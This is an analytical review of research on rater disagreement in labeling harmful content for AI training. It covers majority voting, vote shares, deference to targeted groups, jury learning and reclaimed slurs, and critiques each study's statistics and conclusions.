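In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three classifiers on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labeled hateful, offensive or normal by three raters. All three were versions of BERT, a small language model. The first learned from majority labels and the second from vote shares. The third, modeled on *Dealing with Disagreements*, made a separate prediction for each of the 106 raters who had labeled at least 50 training posts and averaged them to get its final answer.

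| Trained on | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 0.71 |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 0.65 |
| Each rater's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 0.50 |

All three were much less accurate on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training can't recover what a majority vote discards, and that developers should change how they collect labels instead, for example by using a graduated harm scale.

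The accuracy gap is weak evidence for this, because the models were scored against majority labels, which are unreliable on disputed posts. Suppose that, for every post, 60% of people would choose "hateful" and 40% would choose "offensive", and that a classifier always answers "hateful". Three random raters will be unanimous on 28% of posts, and 77% of those labels will be "hateful". On the remaining posts, the majority label will be "hateful" only 60% of the time. The classifier therefore scores 77% on unanimous posts and 60% on disputed ones, although every post is equally contested and no classifier could do better.

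For the same reason, accuracy can't show whether training on vote shares worked. A better test would compare the predicted shares with the real ones, as Kohli did for DICES. The confidence figures are more informative than accuracy, since a model with 71% confidence in its wrong predictions is probably overconfident. Confirming this would require comparing confidence with accuracy on all predictions, not just the wrong ones.

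The test also put the third model at a disadvantage. Muhumuza and colleagues cite *Dealing with Disagreements* as evidence that predicting each rater's labels separately recovers minority views, but they acknowledge that averaging the predictions can erase those views. A fairer test would compare each rater's predicted label with the label that rater gave.

Muhumuza and colleagues emphasize that for 42.6% of disputed test posts (405 of 950), raters disagreed only about whether the post was "hateful" or "offensive". For the other 545, at least one rater called the post normal, so most disputes were about whether the post was harmful at all. Those 545 are the difficult posts for a platform that removes both hateful and offensive content.

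HateXplain's raters also highlighted the words that led to their decision. On posts where they split between hateful and offensive, 58% of the pairs who chose different labels had more than half of their highlighted words in common. This suggests they noticed the same content but had different standards for what counts as hateful. However, an undecided rater would also highlight those words and might choose the other label next time. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three votes per post can't separate different standards from noise, and that their results come from one dataset and one type of model.

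### Averages, majorities and every rating

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how rater groups, rating scales and the handling of disagreement affect a trained assistant. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five responses from a pool of 1,761. A model without safety training had generated these responses to requests about gender. About three people rated each response from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters gave different scores on 85% of responses.

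Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on the ratings with Direct Preference Optimization, one of the methods that skip the reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the untrained models. The middle column is calculated from the counts in the paper:

| How the ratings were combined | Labels this leaves | Change in toxicity |
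|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | Up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement works 53% better than majority voting. But averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also reduces the ratings to one label. The results are therefore stronger evidence against majority voting on a five-point scale than for keeping every rating. If three raters give scores of 1, 2 and 4, the average is still informative, but no score has a majority. Such cases may explain why majority voting barely beat using the first rater alone.

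The amount of data may also matter. Unless Ali and colleagues equalized the training sets, the model trained only on unanimous responses had about a twentieth as many labels as the one trained on every rating.

Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Ali and colleagues converted the same five-point ratings to the shorter scales, and note that this may not preserve the ratings' meaning. The two-point version also dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data.

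The choice of raters had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. Each group contributed the same number of ratings, but each person rated only five responses, so the groups' models learned partly from different responses. All seven language models used the same ratings, so finding the same result in all seven doesn't rule out that it came from who happened to rate which responses.

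The scoring method limits what these experiments can show about fairness, because a lower toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini doesn't mean that a model represents its raters' views better. Ali and colleagues write that inclusive approaches improve safety, but a developer who followed their scores would hire women to rate toxicity and white liberals to rate emotional awareness. They acknowledge that conservatives, gender minorities and older adults were underrepresented, and that GPT-4o-mini may miss cultural nuance. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgments, with 85% agreement.

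### When several answers are acceptable

Raters who must choose one response can't show that they would have accepted the others. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged AI responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three participants, so picking one winner would discard at least one response that most of them accepted.

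Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, two or more responses would have passed on about 80% of prompts, which is nearly the same as the observed figure. The result is therefore little evidence of shared support for particular alternatives. It does show that these participants often found more than one response acceptable, which is still a problem for anyone who treats the winner as the only right answer.

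Chua and colleagues also report that picking a winner for each prompt distorts which responses look popular. The response labeled A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, even though participants accepted B most often. However, 44 prompts had a tie for first place. If the researchers' software broke ties in alphabetical order, that could explain much of A's lead.

Recording only the response a rater picks loses less information for a reward model than for a test of an AI judge, because the reward model learns only that one response is better, not that the other is unacceptable. The effect on a test can be large. Suppose both responses are acceptable on half of the items, and the rater and the judge each pick one at random. They will agree on half of those items. Even if they agree on all the remaining items, the judge scores 75%, even though it never chose a response that people would reject.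 If raters marked every acceptable response, the same judge would score 100%.

AI judges also tend to pick a winner where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on MultiPref, and it chose a winner on 74% of the pairs raters disputed and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. In disputed pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

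Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in WildBench, a test that uses real users' requests. They used their reward model to find the 50 requests most likely to divide people. In 21 of these, some assistants complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always favored compliance. In six others, an assistant asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost in five. An assistant designed to refuse or ask questions in such cases would therefore score poorly, even if its developer had good reasons for the policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive requests from general tests. Reporting the results for these requests separately would also avoid the penalty while still showing how each assistant handles them.

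### Turning vote shares into a decision

The main objection to keeping the spread of votes is that an assistant must still either answer or refuse a request that 60% of raters call harmless and 40% call harmful.

Sometimes the assistant can avoid choosing between raters' conflicting views. In an example from Chua and colleagues, a user asks when Malaysia became independent. The assistant can explain that Malaya became independent in 1957 and that Malaysia was formed in 1963. It can't do this when a user asks for instructions for making a weapon.

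Someone does have to choose a rule, but majority voting is also a rule, and it fixes the decision before the developer has considered how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The experiments so far give little reason to expect more accurate decisions from training on the spread of ratings, which left accuracy almost unchanged in HateXplain and MultiPref. The main advantage of training on the spread is that the developer can see which items are contested and choose, or later change, the rule for handling them.

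The rules can lead to different decisions from the same ratings. In this hypothetical example, two groups score three possible responses from 0 to 10:

| Response | Group X (80% of users) | Group Y (20% of users) | Average | Lower group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Answer with a warning | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Refusal | 3 | 7 | 3.8 | 3 |

The full answer has the highest average score. A threshold rule excludes any response that too many users object to. If the rule allows at most 15% of users to score a response below 3, it excludes the full answer and selects the answer with a warning. Maximizing the score of the worst-off group also selects the answer with a warning. With personalization, group X gets the full answer and group Y gets a refusal.

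A developer can base a threshold on costs. If answering harms each person who objects, and refusing harms everyone else, refusal does less damage when:

share who object > cost of refusing / (cost of refusing + cost of answering)

If answering harms an objector four times as much as refusing harms someone else, the model should refuse when more than 20% of raters object. A 50% threshold, as in majority voting, makes sense only if the two harms are equal. A developer who has kept the vote shares can set a low threshold for weapons and a high one for swearing without collecting new labels. But vote shares don't measure how serious the harm is. Many people may object mildly to a rude joke, while only a few recognize a dangerous instruction. Low thresholds also require many raters, since one mistaken objection among three raters is enough to exceed 20%.

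Xu and colleagues mention MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-served group instead of average satisfaction. It protects a minority that would lose every majority vote, but the developer must decide which groups count. A small group that objects to any discussion of contraception could determine the answer for everyone. Estimates for small groups are also unreliable. If ten groups all have a true average score of 6, and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the lowest estimate will be about 4.5 on average. The developer would then be protecting a group that scored lowest only by chance.

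Siththaranjan and colleagues' 1st-percentile rule is similarly cautious but doesn't require groups. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A response with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 0.3, while one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 1.8. The rule picks the second response, despite its lower average, because people agree about it more. That may be sensible when the disagreement is about harm, but raters also disagree about length and format, and the rule penalizes that disagreement too.

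Personalization gives the highest average satisfaction in the table (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6). Li and colleagues' test on PluriHarms suggests that a person's earlier ratings can help predict their later ones. However, the developer needs enough ratings from each user and has to store information about their values. Personalization also leaves out other people whom an answer puts at risk, and it can't settle decisions that affect everyone at once, such as whether a platform should remove a public comment.

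## Whether people targeted by content should decide if it is harmful

Suppose a comment mocks a religious minority that makes up 13% of raters. Of the minority raters, 80% call the comment unsafe, compared with 30% of the others. In total, 36.5% of raters call it unsafe (0.13 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 0.3), so the majority label is safe, although most of the minority raters disagree. At these rates, the label would change only if the minority made up more than 40% of raters, or if each minority rater's vote counted about 4.5 times as much as a non-minority rater's.

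Some researchers think developers should defer to the targeted group, meaning the people whom an insult, stereotype or threat is about. A developer could give members' votes more weight or use only their votes.

Lowering the threshold for objections would not have the same effect. Labeling a comment unsafe when a third of raters object would change the label in this example. But if the insult were coded, and only 5% of outsiders recognized it, total objections would fall to about 15%, and the comment would be labeled safe even though 80% of members still objected.

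### Arguments for deference

One argument for letting members of a targeted group decide is that they know more about the harm. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members usually have the most relevant experience of the harms their group faces. They cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgments than other raters. Coyne connects this argument to standpoint epistemology, the view that what people can know depends partly on their social position. On this view, outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will harm a group.

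The people targeted by content also bear the harm it does, whereas a rater who wrongly approves an insult aimed at someone else usually loses nothing. This argument for letting the people targeted decide applies even when outsiders understand the insult perfectly.

Recruiting raters at random gives small groups little influence. If 13% of the pool belongs to a group, a panel of five will include no one from that group about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and one member can't win a majority vote alone.

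### Whose views majority labels leave out

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, tested how well majority labels represent individual raters. They calculated Cohen's kappa between each rater's labels and the majority labels on the same items, for eight tasks involving hate speech, sentiment and emotion. Of the 82 raters who judged whether texts expressed disgust, 27 had a kappa below 0.3. Agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 raters who judged whether texts were positive or negative.

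The comparison of demographic groups used only the sentiment data. Agreement with the majority label, measured by kappa, averaged 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. Differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant.

The racial gap is small. If kappas are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen white rater would have a higher kappa than a randomly chosen Black rater about 55% of the time. The reported test implies about 2,390 observations, which is more than the number of raters, so the analysis may have counted some raters more than once.

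Fleisig and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of Black raters in typical pools. That is plausible, but Black raters would also match the majority less often if they agreed less with each other. Because the raters labeled sentiment, the result doesn't show how often majority labels override the people a text insults.

Age may matter similarly. *Dealing with Disagreements* notes that older adults can view aging differently from crowd workers, who tend to be younger.

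### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

When a panel includes no members of the targeted group, a developer could try to predict how its members would have voted. Fleisig and colleagues built a system for this from two language models. One names the groups a text targets. The other uses the text and a description of a rater to predict the score from 0 to 4 that the rater would give. A description might say that the rater is a straight white woman aged 55 to 64 who thinks toxic comments are frequently a problem. The system then predicts scores for raters who belong to the targeted groups.

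Fleisig and colleagues trained and tested the rating model on Kumar and colleagues' survey, which has five raters per comment. The table shows the average error for raters who belonged to a group that the comment targeted:

| What the system predicts | Text alone | Text and descriptions of raters |
|---|---|---|
| One member's score | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Average score of the members who rated the comment | 0.76 | 0.59 |
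| The same average, for comments members found offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The improvement may come from learning how strict individual raters are, rather than what groups think. Fewer than 9% of the descriptions fit more than one rater, and each person rated about 20 comments, so the model could have learned a rater's strictness from their other ratings. When the model was given only a rater's race, its average error across all raters was 0.88, the same as with the text alone. With only gender or LGBTQ status, the error rose to 1.0.

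A group's "average score" is also often one person's score. For a group that makes up 13% of raters, about three quarters of the comments rated by at least one member would be rated by only one.

The system can also misidentify the groups a comment targets. In a check of 100 comments, its answer was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. The errors in the table don't measure how often it correctly finds comments on which the targeted group and the majority disagree, which is what a developer would need it for. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to decide where to collect more ratings from a community, because replacing its members with predictions risks tokenism.

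### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer decide openly whose votes count. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would score any comment. Like a film recommendation system, it learns from each person's past ratings and from the ratings of similar people.
2. Fill the seats of a jury, usually 12, by specifying traits such as race, gender and politics.
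3. Draw raters who fit the seats, predict their scores and average them. Repeat this with 100 juries and take the median result.
4. Show the developer how the jurors voted and what minimal change to the jury would reverse the decision.

The composition can vary with the comment. For example, a developer could reserve six seats for women when a comment includes the hashtag #MeToo.

Choosing the number of seats can decide the outcome. The table applies different juries to the comment about the religious minority, with all unreserved seats going to people outside the group:

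| Seats for the targeted group | Expected share voting "unsafe" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 46.7% | Safe |
| 5 of 12 | 50.8% | Unsafe |
| 6 of 12 | 55% | Unsafe |
| 12 of 12 | 80% | Unsafe |

In an example by Gordon and colleagues, a news-sharing site reserves four jury seats for the group that an article is about. Reserving four seats here would still leave the comment labeled safe.

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities to see what juries people would choose. The moderators read sample comments and designed a jury for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries that Gordon and colleagues analyzed, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. Ten moderators said they had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

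On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions about whether comments were toxic. Raters had disagreed more about the comments whose labels changed (46.4% of pairs of ratings, versus 37.2% for other comments). However, the standard classifier and the jury system are different models, so some decisions might have changed even with a jury that matched the original raters. Running the jury system with both kinds of jury would show how much the choice of jurors mattered.

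The jury system predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only raters' groups had an overall error of 0.81, so most of the overall improvement came from information about individuals.

Still, the jurors never see the comment, and the system can misrepresent their views. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a developer could choose racist jurors or exclude a relevant group. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it. This is better than a majority vote of whoever signed up for the work, but it helps the targeted group only if the developer has to respond to the challenge.

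### When deference makes labels more permissive

Members of a group sometimes object less than outsiders because they recognize harmless uses of language that sound offensive to others. Fleisig and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues in which raters were less likely to find a text in African American English offensive if they learned that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black.

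This experiment supports giving raters more context, but not necessarily replacing them. In a later survey by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, Black and white raters didn't detectably differ in how they rated posts in the dialect.

Reward models also have problems with dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite requests and responses in African American Language, their term for the dialect. They checked whether 17 reward models still gave the preferred response a higher score. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a model scored refusing to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN above revealing it when the text was in mainstream English, but did the reverse when the text was in the dialect.

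All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions of responses than to the versions software had rewritten in the dialect. But when people had written both texts in a pair, 11 of the 17 scored the dialect version higher, some only slightly. The software's unnatural phrasing may explain part of the apparent bias. Mire and colleagues kept the original preference labels after rewriting, so their results don't show whether speakers of the dialect would have chosen differently.

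Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group now use among themselves to express solidarity or pride, are a clearer case for deference. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) inserted various LGBTQ+ slurs into 109 posts by Twitter users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Six gender-queer raters then judged whether the posts were harmful. They labeled 15.5% of posts harmful when assuming the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% when assuming the author didn't.

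The instructions account for some of this gap, because they defined using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority as harmful only if an outsider did it. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 cases in which one rater said harmful and another said harmless, so the final labels leave out some disagreement.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters judge 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs that these communities have reclaimed. For each post, raters said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether they would want this if the author was an outsider.

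Chance and colleagues compared each post's score from Perspective, the toxicity classifier, with the share of raters who would report the post. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores fit these raters' views much better when they imagined the author as an outsider (an average difference of 0.14) than as Black (0.42). For the b-word, the pattern reversed slightly (0.22 for outsiders and 0.18 for women), so deferring to the people targeted would not change the labels for every reclaimed word in the same way.

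Raters sometimes agree about a community's language. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, internal and crowdsourced raters had moderate to high agreement about whether examples were harmful. Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, did better on this slang than on an earlier set of sentences with reclaimed slurs, which suggests that the slurs themselves cause many of its mistakes.

The argument that a group's members should decide because they bear the harm is especially strong for reclaimed words. Members are insulted when a developer fails to remove a hostile use, and they lose a way of speaking when it removes a friendly one. But deferring to members also requires knowing who wrote the text, and a classifier often has only the text itself.

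### When members disagree or are hard to recruit

A targeted group may have no single view to defer to. In Chance and colleagues' study, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was at most 0.33 on every question about the three words. On whether to report a post, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.25. One post said that women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense.

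Low agreement among members of a targeted group is not a reason to prefer outsiders, who may disagree just as much. Chance and colleagues had no outside raters for comparison, and their raters had little context and no training. Agreement within racial and ethnic groups was also low in DICES, but the most common answers among white raters still differed noticeably from those among all other raters.

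Deferring to the targeted group is less decisive when its members disagree. If only 55% of members consider a comment unsafe, the majority label from a small panel of them will often be wrong for the group as a whole. Even the right label would be misleading if presented as "the group's view", so the developer should report that members are divided.

The members a developer can recruit may also differ from the rest of the group. Chance and colleagues recruited through organizations for people working in AI, such as Queer in AI, and so did Dorn and colleagues. Four of Dorn and colleagues' raters gave their ages, and all four were between 25 and 34. Chance and colleagues state that they don't claim their results generalize. Of the 54 people who completed their initial survey, 21 finished the rating task.

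People who favor deferring to the targeted group can reply that ordinary rater pools are also unrepresentative and include fewer members of the group. This is a fair reason to consult a small sample, but not to treat its members' judgment as final. Even in a random sample of 13 members, if 80% objected, the 95% margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way.

### When groups conflict

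A text can also target two groups at once. Of the 300 posts in Chance and colleagues' study, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs, and one rater was uncomfortable judging posts that referred to groups the rater didn't belong to. This isn't a problem if both groups object, but Fleisig and colleagues point out that their method may not work well for texts that set groups against each other, such as a claim that members of one group hurt another.

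The system pools the members of all targeted groups, so a large group can outvote a small one. Deferring to the people targeted was supposed to prevent this. A developer could instead count each group separately and label the text unsafe if any of them objects. This protects small groups from insults, but it also lets a group suppress accusations against it, including true ones.

Groups affected by the same content sometimes want incompatible things. Gay readers could see the comment in D3CODE about same-sex marriage and God's law as an attack, while religious readers might see its removal as an attack on their faith. If the two groups disagree, someone still has to write a rule for choosing between their answers.

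### Identity and knowledge

Members of a group don't necessarily know much about the insults aimed at it. Goyal and colleagues' pools of African American and LGBTQ raters differed little from the control pool on average, and in Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues' survey, racial attitudes predicted ratings far better than race did. The results for models given only raters' groups support the same conclusion.

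A developer who wants knowledgeable raters can test them directly by asking them to explain a coded phrase or describe what usually follows a certain kind of threat. An outsider who has studied online harassment may do better on such a test than a member of the targeted group who has never encountered it. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that asking raters about their experiences online could also reduce the need to collect sensitive information such as sexual orientation.

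This objection weakens the argument that targeted people know more about the harm, but not the argument that they bear it. A member who misses the meaning of a coded insult may still suffer if other people act on it. That is a reason to protect the group's interests, and working out what those interests require may take both well-informed members and outside specialists.

### Insults and dangerous instructions

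Deferring to the people targeted by content works best when the harm lies largely in how they experience it. Fleisig and colleagues limit their argument to statements that may stereotype, demean or otherwise harm a demographic group. Instructions for making a poison don't target a particular group, since anyone could be a victim. Potential victims also have no special knowledge of whether the recipe works, so a developer needs a toxicologist to judge that.

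Coyne similarly distinguishes offensiveness, which he thinks requires consulting community standards, from questions such as whether a medication dose is correct. He recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and choosing, for each one, who rates it and how to combine their votes.

Some requests need judgment from both specialists and the people who could be targeted. Suppose a user asks how to find out whether a coworker is transgender. A privacy specialist can say whether the method in the answer would work, while transgender people are better placed to say what could happen to the coworker afterward. A single harm rating would combine these judgments, so many poorly informed votes on one question could hide a good answer to the other.

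### What gives the group its say

How much a developer should defer also depends on what raters are for. Each of the roles that Coyne describes supports a different form of deference, shown here for the comment about the religious minority:

| Role of raters | Whom to recruit | What to do about the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who apply the designers' policy accurately | Follow the policy, which may adopt the minority's standard |
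| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, from varied backgrounds | Give members more weight if they recognize a harm that others miss |
| Give evidence about a community's standards | A representative sample of that community | Record that 80% of members and 30% of others object |
| Exercise authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Follow the panel's decision, perhaps with guaranteed influence for minorities |

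If raters are there to apply the designers' judgment, the people targeted by content have no independent claim to decide whether it is harmful. The designers can adopt the group's standard and later overrule it. If raters instead provide evidence about harm, the group members' votes deserve extra weight only where they can add information that other raters lack, and better evidence can outweigh them.

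In Coyne's account, raters have authority because they represent the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments. Being the target of an insult doesn't give someone this authority. A jury made up entirely of the targeted group would therefore lack it, although Coyne notes that some people think small minorities should have guaranteed influence.

Coyne cites jury learning as an example of the authority model, but the juries in Gordon and colleagues' experiment fit that model poorly. Individual moderators picked the jurors, deliberately made the juries unrepresentative of the original pool, and could have picked different jurors if they disliked the result. Such juries are closer to an extension of the moderators' own judgment.

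Coyne warns that developers can appear to give raters responsibility while keeping control of the outcome, and Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use juries to evade blame. A developer who chooses the jury, predicts its votes and can replace its members is still responsible for the decision, including any harm the label causes, even if every juror belongs to the targeted group.
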